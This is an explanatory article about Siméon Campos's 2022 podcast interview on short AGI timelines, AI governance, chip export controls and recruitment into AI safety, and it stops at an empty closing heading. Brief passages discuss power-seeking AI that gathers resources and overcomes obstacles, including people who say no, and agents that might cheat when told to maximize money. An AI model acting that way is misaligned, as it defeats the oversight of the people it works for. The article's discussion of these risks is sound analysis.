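# Siméon Campos on The Inside View: short AGI timelines, AI governance and field-building

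## What is this episode, and who is speaking?

"Simeon Campos on Short Timelines, AI Governance and AI Alignment Field Building" is an episode of *The Inside View*, a podcast about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It lasts 2 hours, 3 minutes and 58 seconds. The host, Michaël Trazzi, recorded it in October 2022 and published it in 2023. His guest, Siméon Campos, had helped start a French organization that introduces students to AI safety. Campos expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, to arrive soon. Much of the conversation is about what this would mean for policy and recruitment if he was right.

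### The podcast

The show's name comes from forecasting, and Trazzi explains it in *About* with the first definition he found on Google. Someone taking an inside view predicts from the details of the problem at hand, while someone taking an outside view predicts from how similar past cases turned out. For AGI, an inside view would start from what current models can do, how fast they are improving and what they still lack. An outside view might start from the record of earlier predictions of human-level AI, many of which failed, or from how long other major technologies took to spread. Inside views can mislead because a detailed causal story tends to feel more likely than it is, and outside views are hard to apply here because people disagree about which past cases AGI resembles.

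Trazzi wants *The Inside View* to be a place where people discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In episode notes about Breandan Considine, a doctoral student at McGill University who is far more relaxed about AI risk than most alignment researchers, Trazzi says he sometimes invites guests who don't share his worries so that people in AI can talk to each other and coordinate better. Other guests include Emil Wallner, a developer who favors open source and faster progress, and Holly Elmore, who organizes protests to pause AI. Curtis Huebner, head of alignment at the open-source research group EleutherAI, has short timelines like Campos and told Trazzi in a later episode that his median year for AGI was around 2028.

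### Siméon Campos

Trazzi introduces Campos in his notes as the founder of EffiSciences and SaferAI, who works mostly on AI governance and alignment field-building. Governance covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that influence how people develop and use AI. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Field-building means recruiting, training and organizing people to work on AI safety.

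EffiSciences is a French non-profit that tries to direct scientific research toward urgent problems, including AI safety, biological risks and climate change. It began in January 2022, according to *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023), so it was about nine months old when Trazzi interviewed Campos. Calling Campos its "founder" slightly overstates his role. He is a cofounder according to *Siméon Campos*, a short OECD biography, and jeremy a, an Effective Altruism Forum user who now leads research at a French AI policy group, also describes himself as a cofounder.

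Campos also founded SaferAI, which works on auditing and risk management for general-purpose AI, but its start is harder to date. Adam Gleave, who awarded it a grant through the funding platform Manifund, says it started in 2023. Yet according to Trazzi's chapter list, he and Campos discussed SaferAI in the second minute of their October 2022 conversation. Most likely Campos already had the project and the name in 2022, and the organization took its present shape the following year.

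Before Campos began warning about language models, he had worked with them commercially. He spent a year on a language-model startup in 2021, according to *Simeon Campos*, a profile by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. He was also early in his career. The Manifund grant page, written when SaferAI already had a staff and a track record, still lists him among its junior people. By the time the episode came out, he had started a newsletter, *Navigating AI Risk*, whose first post was about slowing AI down.

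Since then he has moved further into standards and risk management, as a technical expert at the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. In April 2025 SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a speaker page from a Singapore government conference, listed him as SaferAI's chief executive, while the OECD biography lists him as founder and board member. In a later interview, Foresight Institute's *Siméon Campos*, he said that safe AGI could prevent a catastrophe and might also lead to a "eucatastrophe", a sudden turn for the better. His work on risk therefore doesn't imply that he opposes AGI as such.

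### How the conversation runs

Trazzi divided the recording into 25 chapters. Many of the titles are worded as claims, such as "AI Regulation Is Easier In Short Timelines", but they are an editor's short labels and leave out the reasons and hedges. The table groups the chapters by subject and gives each one's start time.

| Part | Length | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 13 minutes | Introduction (0:00); Campos's two organizations (1:12); auditing (2:31); how many people alignment needs (4:56); what alignment is (11:08) |
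| Timelines and danger | 60 minutes | GPT-3's reasoning (13:07); regulation if AGI is near (17:11); why few people know about alignment (24:33); AI that writes code (32:02); scarce technical talent (36:08); fast takeoff (37:58); falling markets (43:52); how intelligent a harmful AI must be (45:55); stating confidence in numbers (49:38); reinforcement learning for coding models (54:36); bets on AGI (58:21); power-seeking AI (1:01:47); the chance of longer timelines (1:06:43) |
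| Coordination and chips | 26 minutes | Coordination (1:12:43); compute governance (1:22:49); limits on chip exports to China (1:32:32) |
| Outreach | 26 minutes | Neglect of governance and field-building (1:38:20); students (1:44:42); bootcamps (1:53:04); closing thoughts (2:01:33) |

Auditing means having an outside expert check a model or a company against stated requirements. It comes up almost immediately in the episode and is discussed for less than two and a half minutes, though it later became the center of Campos's work.

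Two terms are central to this hour-long episode. A person's timelines are their estimate of when AGI will arrive, best stated as probabilities spread over years. People often give only the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, but this doesn't show how widely the probabilities are spread. Someone with a median of 2028 may still think there is a 25% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2040. Short timelines are estimates that AGI will come soon. In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), an essay he posted under the name simeon_c two months after the recording, Campos used 2030 as the cutoff.

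Any such estimate also depends on what counts as AGI. Trazzi later made an explainer episode about the AI researcher Richard Ngo's attempt to define the term more precisely. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would beat most experts at tasks they can do in a minute, and a one-month AGI would also beat them at month-long projects. A forecaster can then give a different date for each value of t, and two people who seem to disagree about AGI may have different values in mind.

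Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, since AGI could come in 2027 and then improve slowly, or come in 2060 and far surpass humans within a month. A feedback loop could make takeoff fast, with AI systems that write code speeding up AI research, which then yields better systems. Trazzi's chapter title describes fast takeoff as "asymptotic" improvement. In the mathematical sense, that would be faster than exponential growth, because each doubling would take less time than the one before instead of the same time.

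The same hour includes chapters on what such systems might do. "Power-seeking" AI means systems that gather money, access or computing resources because these help with almost any goal, including goals nobody meant to give them. Trazzi also set aside six minutes for scenarios in which AGI arrives later than Campos expected.

Coordination is the longest chapter, at ten minutes. As in an arms race, a company or a government might prefer to go slowly but fear that a rival will not. One proposed way around this is compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling the chips and data centers it needs. Chips are physical goods, so officials can count them, track them and block their sale. The United States did something similar on October 7, 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. This is most likely the "recent ban" in the title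 of the next chapter.

The last part is about outreach, and uses the work of EffiSciences as an example of field-building. In the month of the recording, EffiSciences ran a hackathon for about 150 students on robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when the data it is used on differ from its training data. It also ran ten-day bootcamps in the countryside, with about seven hours of technical work a day at the start. Participants went from the basics of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, to writing their own transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. In the evenings they discussed AI safety.

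Trazzi titled one chapter "Bootcamps Are Better Medium Of Outreach", and figures that EffiSciences published eight months later support this. Dana and colleagues counted 36 participants at two bootcamps, 16 of whom became highly involved in AI safety. Two hackathons drew about 150 students, three of whom became highly involved. The bootcamps cost around €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for each person who became highly involved. The hackathons cost about €12,000 in total, or roughly €4,000 for each such person. These are the organizers' own counts, in a post that Campos helped with. Also, a student who gives up ten days for a course on AI safety is probably keen already, so some of the gap must come from who applied.

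Dana and colleagues did try to allow for this. They estimated that each bootcamp led to 3.7 full-time workers' worth of AI safety work that would not have happened otherwise. Even if that is right, it looks small beside the title of an early chapter, "We Need 10K People Working On Alignment", since reaching that number would take about 2,700 bootcamps. Dana and colleagues also found that many of the students they had trained could not get a first internship in the field.

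### AI in October 2022

Trazzi warns in the notes that much of the discussion reflects what people knew in October 2022. His examples are GPT-3 and ACT-1, which he and Campos talk about where listeners in 2023 would expect newer systems. (The notes contain a slip, contrasting GPT-3 with GPT-3. Trazzi presumably meant GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.)

OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. It continues a text by predicting likely next words, so people got it to do useful things by writing an opening that the answer would naturally complete. In September 2022, the startup Adept had shown ACT-1, which carried out typed requests in a web browser by clicking and typing, an early sign of AI that acts as well as writes. Trazzi names AutoGPT as the newer counterpart to ACT-1. AutoGPT is a program that has a language model split a goal into steps and work through them. It appeared at the end of March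 2023, so at least five months passed between the recording and the episode's release.

ChatGPT came out in that gap, on November 30, 2022. Its main ingredients already existed. In January 2022 OpenAI had presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, and specialists had noticed. Trazzi interviewed Aran Komatsuzaki, a lead researcher on the open model GPT-J, in June 2022. When he released the recording in July 2023, he remarked on how excited Komatsuzaki had been about InstructGPT, given how useful it later proved for ChatGPT. But in October 2022 the public did not yet have a chatbot that anyone could open and talk to, and most people outside the field still found the idea of AGI within a decade exotic.

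The delay helps anyone checking Campos's forecasts, because nothing he told Trazzi could draw on ChatGPT's success. His essay on timelines and governance could have, since he posted it on December 19, 2022, nineteen days after ChatGPT launched. This account of his views relies on the show notes and on dated writings like that essay, which may not match what he said in the interview.

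## Why did Campos expect AGI soon, and how has that held up?

The chapter titles Trazzi gave this hour of the conversation form an argument when read in order. Language models can already reason a little. Models that write code will speed up AI research, and faster research will produce better coding models. Research lacks technical talent most, so AI that can do a researcher's work could speed it up enormously. A falling stock market would delay this only somewhat, and AI could do serious damage without being especially intelligent.

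In his December 2022 essay, Campos gave 85% odds that, if AGI comes before 2030, an organization already trying to build it will get there first, but he gave no odds that AGI will come before 2030. The closest he came was a comment the next day, posted as simeon_c, saying he had "fairly short timelines". The steps of his argument are therefore much easier to check against events than his timeline is.

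### From GPT-3 to AI that writes code

In October 2022 many researchers would have disputed the title "GPT-3 Is Already Decent At Reasoning". GPT-3 solved a surprising number of arithmetic and logic problems for a text predictor, and more when the prompt told it to work step by step. An optimist could conclude that reasoning is a by-product of prediction and that larger models would be better at it. A skeptic could answer that GPT-3 also failed on problems a child can solve, and that its successes might have come from similar problems in its training text. Campos suspected that prejudice also played a part. He wrote in the same thread that even after ChatGPT, people assumed human intelligence was "very specific" and unbeatable, which stopped them from seeing how powerful the technology was.

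So far, the evidence has favored the optimists in this dispute. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Reaching this level required reinforcement learning as well as larger models, which is the "RL" in Trazzi's chapter title "RL On Top Of Coding AIs".

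RL (reinforcement learning) is training by trial and reward. A coding model writes many versions of a program, a computer runs each one against a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind that pass. A model trained this way can become better at coding than the people whose text it learned from, which is unlikely if it only imitates them. The computer can also check millions of attempts without anyone reading them.

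OpenAI used this approach for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled that short timelines became widespread in the AI world after those models came out, but that by late 2025 people's forecasts were longer than before the release. These swings suggest that forecasts follow the latest news. Coding models kept improving, and Chiang reports in *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, drawing on an interview with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that OpenAI's Codex now does most of the coding inside the company.

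### How the loop works, and what could break it

An AI researcher has an idea, writes code to try it, runs the experiment on expensive chips, studies the result and decides what to do next. A coding model shortens the coding stage. Researchers use the time saved to build the next model, which shortens that stage further and may take over some of the others. Campos wasn't alone in expecting this. Trazzi titled one chapter of his interview with Collin Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley, "Plausibly Automating AI Research In The Next Five Years".

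The loop runs away if better AI speeds up research more than the shrinking supply of easy ideas slows it down. Suppose AI becomes twice as capable in the first year, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years, and even an infinite number would take only five. That is the "asymptotic" improvement in Trazzi's title on fast takeoff. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, AI still helps to build AI, but ten doublings take 26 years. Nobody thinks real progress follows either curve exactly, or continues to infinity, but the example shows why two people can both believe in the loop and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

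Automating coding isn't enough on its own. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed. The other half is mostly thinking and waiting for experiments, some of which better programming can't speed up. For example, a training method may look good on a small model and fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks of computing. The number of chips also limits research. A thousand AI researchers sharing the chips of a hundred human researchers can have more ideas, and perhaps choose better among them, but they can't run ten times as many experiments of the same size.

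Checking is harder to quantify. Reinforcement learning works so well for code because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but it's harder for a computer to check whether a research question was worth asking. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* presents 14 common mistakes collected by the Oxford researcher, including the assumption that AI research is "just hill-climbing", which means making small changes and keeping whatever raises a score. AI is already good at that, but somebody has to choose the score. Even in ordinary programming, where checking is comparatively easy, it has become the slow part. In April 2026 Willison wrote in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that "the bottleneck has moved to testing".

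In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo argued over how much such obstacles matter. Useful AI products had arrived about two years later than Cotra had once pictured, and she expected plenty of practical problems before AI could speed up its own development much. Kokotajlo agreed about the products, but he thought much of the delay came from making them fit for the general public, and that a company could use the same abilities internally much sooner. Codex's role at OpenAI suggests he was right about internal adoption, but the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up research.

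### What METR's time horizons add

The best-known measure of progress along this path is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at in half its attempts. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person working without AI. The time the agent spends doesn't count, as METR's Joel Becker explained in a talk summarized by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers. Successful agents tend to finish early in a run, so Becker sees more to gain from making agents reliable than from making them faster.

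In March 2025 the best time horizon was about one hour. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, which would have taken a horizon of exactly one hour to about 47 hours over the same 20 months.

The two figures differ because they were calculated differently. The simple division compares measurements made on different sets of tasks, since the 27 hours come from a newer and harder set. It also uses only two points, either of which may lie above or below the general trend, whereas a fitted trend averages out such deviations across many models. Finally, the division counts time up to the report, but a model has usually been out for a while before anyone writes about it. If the record-holding model came out in September, the same calculation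 gives 3.8 months.

At either pace, models would manage month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) in the autumn of 2027 and year-long ones around the end of 2028. By Ngo's definition, that begins to look like a one-year AGI before Campos's cutoff of 2030, but only for software, and with success only half the time. METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. METR also finds, though with less precise measurements, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, which weakens the objection that they improve only where answers can be checked automatically.

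The trend has also steepened. In early 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. At that pace, the best models would now have a time horizon of about 7 hours instead of 27. A feedback loop would produce this kind of acceleration, but so would a rush of investment or a one-time gain from applying reinforcement learning to code, and we can't tell these causes apart from time horizons. As Becker's talk makes clear, AI agents and people work separately in these tests, so the results don't show how much faster a research team becomes when it uses AI.

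### Talent, chips and money

Trazzi's title "Technical Talent Is The Bottleneck In AI Research" matters to the argument because AI could supply that talent. Campos gave some of the reasoning in his essay, where he wrote that large models take accumulated expertise and that the leading companies rely on "huge internal libraries and repositories of tricks" that a newcomer couldn't rebuild in a couple of years. He therefore thought OpenAI or DeepMind were most likely to reach AGI first.

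Yet a footnote in the same essay gives a good counterexample. Campos noted that leading researchers had left the big labs to start companies like Adept and Cohere, which had the expertise, but he thought most of them would lack the money and computing power of OpenAI and DeepMind. In the comments, he also argued that another $10 billion would probably make some labs "move way faster". If only skilled people were in short supply, much of that money would go into bidding up their salaries. In writing, he seems to have thought that both talent and computing power held research back.

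Four years on, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) supports that mixed view. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent growth in model capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates have typically been too high. This strengthens the case that clever researchers matter, and also the case for the loop, since AI can improve methods without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Testing new methods takes chips, so the claim that talent is *the* bottleneck is too strong.

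The chapter "Bear Market Can Somewhat Delay The Arrival Of AGI" was also about money. Technology shares had fallen steeply in 2022, and investors might have stopped paying for larger models. In December Campos guessed that even the most expensive training runs cost no more than about $200 million, or one hundred-thousandth of the $20 trillion US economy. On his figures, a few rich companies could keep paying for such runs through a slump. ChatGPT set off an investment boom within weeks of the recording, so nobody found out whether they would.

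The boom led Campos to a second feedback loop, which runs through investment instead of code. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, he guessed, again as simeon_c, that it would bring forward OpenAI's next generation of models by about three months. In this loop, each release persuades more people that AI is unlike other technologies, so more money flows into chips and everything else the labs need. A few months gained now would then bring AGI forward by more than a few months. His three-month figure is hard to check because we can't observe what OpenAI would have done if Claude 3 had never come out. The investment loop doesn't depend on automated research, so it could have shortened timelines even if coding models had disappointed.

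### What he thought was dangerous

Two of the chapters are about harm. "AGI Need Not Require Much Intelligence To Do Damage" is about how AI could be dangerous without being exceptionally intelligent. Criminals of ordinary ability already break into computers and cheat people out of money, and software with the same ability could run in thousands of copies, day and night. In April 2023, Campos's newsletter, Navigating AI Risks, listed hacking and disinformation among the foreseeable misuses of AI, alongside the existential risks that worry some experts. If this is right, serious harm could come before AGI, so the arrival of AGI is the wrong deadline for safety work.

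The other chapter, "Power-Seeking AIs Are The Objects Of Concern", is about unintended harm from systems that seek resources because resources are useful for almost any task. Critics often reply that this treats a program as if it had desires. Campos later tried to describe the risk without assuming desires. He wrote that he avoids the word "goals" because it causes so much confusion, and instead asks how hard a task is and how well a system must overcome obstacles to finish it. Longer tasks contain more obstacles, which can include people who say no, so in this version the risk grows as models take on longer tasks.

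Agents' behavior also depends on the task. AI Digest ran a public experiment in which several AI agents raised money for charity together, and the agents behaved rather sweetly. Campos, writing as simeon_c, supported the project but thought the setup was unusually favorable to good behavior because all the agents shared a charitable goal. He thought agents told to make as much money as possible might behave worse, and he wanted the organizers to report cheating and other dark tendencies too.

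### The case for longer timelines

In 2022, some people who doubted short timelines bet money on their view. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, challenged a claim that there was a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Two people took the bet, which depended on signs of rapid progress rather than on AGI itself. By November 4, 2022, about when Trazzi was interviewing Campos, Barnett expected to lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu followed in December. Campos also wanted to bet. He asked Haydn Belfield, a governance researcher who doubted that AI would make substantial leaps by 2030, to name an event they could bet on, but Belfield didn't take up the offer in that thread.

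Someone can lose a bet about AI progress and still expect AGI to be far off, and Ege Erdil makes the most careful case for timelines of decades. In the 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, he gave real weight to the models that predict early dates, but he thought they probably leave out important considerations and have too little evidence behind them to support such extraordinary predictions. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he debates Barnett, who by then favored shorter timelines, and their dates for major milestones differ by a factor of two or three. They discuss Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can easily do some things people find hard, like chess, but do poorly at things people do without thinking. Erdil's side argues that models still lack skills such as agency and common sense. They also discuss whether AI will transform the economy mainly through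 highly capable automated researchers or through the widespread automation of ordinary work. If it happens mainly through ordinary work, a feedback loop of automated research inside a few laboratories would not be enough.

The growth from 1 hour to 27 has weakened the point about agency, at least for software. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) shows where it still holds. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met its standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.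 They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, a serious flaw in a loop where AI would have to judge its own research.

After all this progress, specialists still disagree about as much as Campos and his critics did. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed (2026). Three days later, Ord told Wiblin that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for a fully automated AI researcher. If it succeeds on time, self-improving AI will have 21 months to produce AGI before 2030.

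## What did short timelines change in his advice on governance and recruiting?

Campos thought that someone expecting AGI in five to ten years should work on different things from someone expecting it in fifteen to twenty, because many ways of reducing the risk take a long time to have an effect. He allowed that a difference of a year or two changes little. He wrote his December essay partly in reply to Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, who had argued in 2022 that disagreement about dates matters little, roughly because people should do the same things whenever AGI arrives.

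### Before and after 2030

Posting as simeon_c, Campos predicted that if AGI came before 2030, the world would look much like it did in 2022. AGI would come from one of the fewer than 15 companies already trying to build it (85%), a few firms would still control the supply of chips (60%), and national policy would have had no strong positive effect (70%). If AGI came later, he expected more companies in the race (90%), some governments in it too (80%), and more chip suppliers (90%). He was also 85% confident that China was more likely to lead after 2030 than before, but he gave it only a 35% chance of catching up with Western companies by 2035.

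His advice follows from these two pictures:

| Advice | Matters more if AGI comes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a security mindset inside AI companies | before 2030 | 85% |
| Recruit senior researchers and highly motivated young people | before 2030 | 80% |
| Beware of large coordination efforts | before 2030 | 80% |
| Focus on corporate governance | before 2030 | 75% |
| Avoid publicizing AGI risk to the general public | before 2030 | 60% |
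| Build the community in general | after 2030 | 90% |
| Build an AI safety community in China | after 2030 | 80% |
| Coordinate with national governments | after 2030 | 65% |

Campos's 75% for corporate governance is his confidence that it matters more if AGI comes before 2030 than if it comes later, not the chance that it will work. He explained this in a footnote, but at least one reader missed it. The forecaster Misha Yagudin objected that such numbers, even read correctly, leave out the interesting part, how much more a strategy matters. Someone could be 90% sure that community building matters more if AGI comes after 2030 and still think the difference is tiny. Campos replied that vague odds at least show how confident he is, and he warned in the essay that he expected to revise many of his claims.

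He favored work on companies because there were still few of them and some of their governance staff already worried about AGI. Persuading one researcher at a leading lab could mean more alignment work, less work on making models powerful, and better odds that the first AGI is safe. One commenter doubted that polite requests from activists lead companies to accept costly restraints, and thought companies mostly accept them when a state forces them to. Campos agreed with much of this. He said too many people were working on national policy and too few on companies, but he wasn't telling people to drop national policy.

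### Would governments act in time?

The 70% estimate depends on what counts as a strong effect. Campos's example was a rule forcing labs to keep their most advanced models disconnected from any network during training. A government could therefore pass many AI laws without proving him wrong. He thought the United States would act on existential risk only with strong public support, and that public opinion would probably take more than seven years to shift that far.

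Yet Trazzi titled one seven-minute chapter of the interview "AI Regulation Is Easier In Short Timelines". "Easier" may refer to the number of parties involved. A government regulating 15 companies with a handful of chip suppliers has a simpler job than one facing 50 companies and several rival states, though it may still run out of time. Or Campos may have grown more pessimistic between October and December; the title isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

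Haydn Belfield, the governance researcher who declined to bet with him, thought Campos was underestimating states. Belfield wrote that in the 1990s and 2000s, people expected private companies and criminals to dominate cyber weapons. Private firms did much of the development, but states funded and directed it and were behind the largest attacks, including Stuxnet and NotPetya. He expected states to play a similar role in AI, and thought this would not require any government to run its own Apollo program.

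Campos answered that governments can act ambitiously on subjects nobody is watching, but do the least that will satisfy everyone on subjects that voters and the media care about. He expected AI to get plenty of attention. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, because if strong policy needs public support and public attention produces weak policy, there is hardly any way to get strong policy. He made a partial exception for the European Union, which he thought was freer from voters' daily worries, but he doubted that its rules would remove the worst risks from American and British companies.

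He also thought that state involvement would be harmful by default, since governments would probably pay labs to go faster. To find out how far he and Belfield disagreed, he asked whether a national government would spend more than $1 billion in one year on a collaboration with a lab to speed up AGI research. If Belfield thought this more likely than not by 2030, Campos said he would put more weight on national policy, mainly to stop the British and American governments from doing something really bad. Belfield thought such partnerships more likely than not if AI came close to a substantial leap, but he doubted that AI would get that close by 2030.

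The best-known candidates so far fall short. The Stargate data-center project, which President Trump announced in January 2025, relies on private money. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, but these were for defense applications and together total less than $1 billion.

The test may also measure the wrong thing. Belfield had predicted that states would be central to how companies develop and deploy AI, and a state can be central without spending Campos's billion. The US government has taken two such steps that needed no research budget. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026) describes how it imposed global export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a decision now before a federal appeals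 court.

### Chips

Compute governance is feasible because so few firms can make the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. A rule that binds these firms affects almost everyone who trains a large model. Newcomers can't easily get around such a rule, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars to build and the research behind it costs far more. Campos suggested, for example, encouraging suppliers to build safety mechanisms into the chips.

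A commenter pointed out that this would be slow. Engineers would have to develop the mechanisms, governments would have to require them, and several more years would pass before the new chips outnumbered the old. He added that compute governance needs governments, and Campos expected little from them. Campos conceded that new hardware would take time but said that large training runs can be monitored without it. He also thought that international coordination depends on a couple of people in each government, and that winning them over is different from changing national policy.

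The export controls of October 7, 2022 suggest he was right that a few officials can move quickly. The controls barred American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. An analysis that TYPE III AUDIO recorded for a course on AI governance calls them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* credits the Biden administration with foresight. The administration acted before ChatGPT was released, when few people outside the labs believed that more data and computing power would keep improving models.

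So a government took drastic action on AI with little public attention, much as Campos's account of quiet subjects would predict. But its purpose was to hold China back, and American labs remained free to train whatever they liked. The controls therefore show that such measures work, but not that a government would use them for safety. They also made his advice on China harder to follow. The essay warned against presenting AI governance as a contest between the US and China, in case Chinese developers came to see safety as something domineering Americans were imposing on them.

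Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the controls may also backfire by 2035, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He says the White House knew of this danger when it drafted the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines. Campos had similarly written in his essay that the controls might slow China down but would also make it try harder than ever.

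Coordination among many countries or companies is slower still. Campos advised either starting to build the necessary coalitions right away or working with whoever moves fastest.

### Whom to recruit

"We Need 10K People Working On Alignment" is an odd goal for someone with short timelines. A field of 1,000 people would have to grow by about 38% a year to reach 10,000 between the recording and 2030. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that effective altruism, the movement many AI safety workers come from, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, reaching 10,000 would take between 10 and 24 years.

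The field doesn't seem close to 10,000 people today either. Ord recalls that ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. He says it now has "hundreds of practitioners". Technical researchers would have to outnumber them many times over for the total to reach 10,000.

In the essay, Campos cared more about who joins the field than how many people do. He wrote that if AGI is near, recruiters should look for senior researchers and for young people motivated enough to contribute within a few years. He guessed that over the next five years, a senior researcher who starts to care about safety is worth at least ten junior ones, although senior people are much harder to persuade. Undergraduates who want to finish their standard studies first would mostly join too late to help.

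EffiSciences' first year gives some support to this advice. Dana and colleagues reported that the group had reached 700 students and that 43 people had become highly engaged, together doing as much AI safety work as 23 full-time workers. Talks reached 250 students, but only about ten kept in touch. Four self-study groups of five people each, most of whom had already attended a bootcamp, had trouble scheduling meetings and soon lost members. The organizers concluded that most of their impact would come from a very small number of people, whom they could often recognize in advance as exceptionally bright or motivated.

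The bootcamps did best, and they spread under the name ML4Good. CeSIA, a French AI safety center that grew out of the same work, says organizers have repeated them a dozen times around the world. Segerie, who founded the program, describes it as funded by the European Commission (*CV Segerie 2026*). Its organizers have since begun recruiting working professionals as well as students, partly because they think timelines are getting shorter.

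There is less evidence on what the camps achieve. EffiSciences reported that participants' average rating of their own understanding rose from 2.76 to 3.47, and that they gave an average of 9 out of 10 for whether they would recommend the camp. People tend to give generous ratings when they have just spent a week or more in the countryside with new friends, and neither number measures what participants did afterwards.

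For comparison, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organizers, found that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. EffiSciences counted 44% of its early bootcamp participants as highly involved, a broader category that included people who were still studying or who wrote blog posts, so the two figures don't conflict. A better test of a camp's effect would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. ML4Good could run one, since each of its camps has drawn 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places.

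Students can also move into AI safety work more quickly than Campos feared. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their student group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in one academic year, though they call it an outlier. They advise other groups to pick out promising people early and invest heavily in them, which is close to what Campos recommended.

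### Whether to tell the public

Campos was least sure of his advice to avoid publicizing AGI risk. He reasoned that it's hard to explain why AI is dangerous without saying that it's powerful, and a government that hears both may remember only the power. He told commenters that very few people at an AI industry summit that autumn had known about GPT-3, and that a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI if its leaders understood what was coming. He also feared that each country would decide to build a safe AGI before China could build a dangerous one.

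Karl von Wendt, a novelist with a forthcoming book about AGI risk, strongly disagreed. He argued that anyone capable of building AGI was already watching AI progress, so silence would not hide AGI's power from governments and would leave the public unaware of the danger. He hoped that public concern would also change how AI researchers see their own work. Campos replied that researchers in San Francisco care about their peers' opinion, not the public's, and urged von Wendt to talk to people in industry and policy before publishing. Von Wendt said he would publish anyway.

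The essay says its advice holds only while governments know little about AGI. That was the situation both were arguing about, and it was already ending because ChatGPT was out. By April 2023 Campos was writing for policymakers himself, and according to the Foresight Institute he now speaks about AI risks to broader audiences. This was consistent with the exception he had made, but the strategy had lasted only about four months, which was too short to be much use to anyone planning for 2030.

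The first issue of his newsletter, on slowing AI down, discussed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A pause might prevent a race to the bottom on safety and give society time to adapt and write basic laws. The issue also discussed a complete shutdown and a conditional slowdown, which would last as long as models kept failing on safety and posed high risks to society. A conditional slowdown would give companies a reason to fix the failures, whereas a six-month pause would end whether or not anyone had fixed them.

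*Regulate or Compete?*, the newsletter's second issue, argued that the US could govern AI effectively and still keep its lead, in answer to the usual objection that China would catch up. The debate over slowing down was still going in August 2026, when Lawfare interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about a detailed plan for delaying superintelligence. He had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

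### Planning for more than one date

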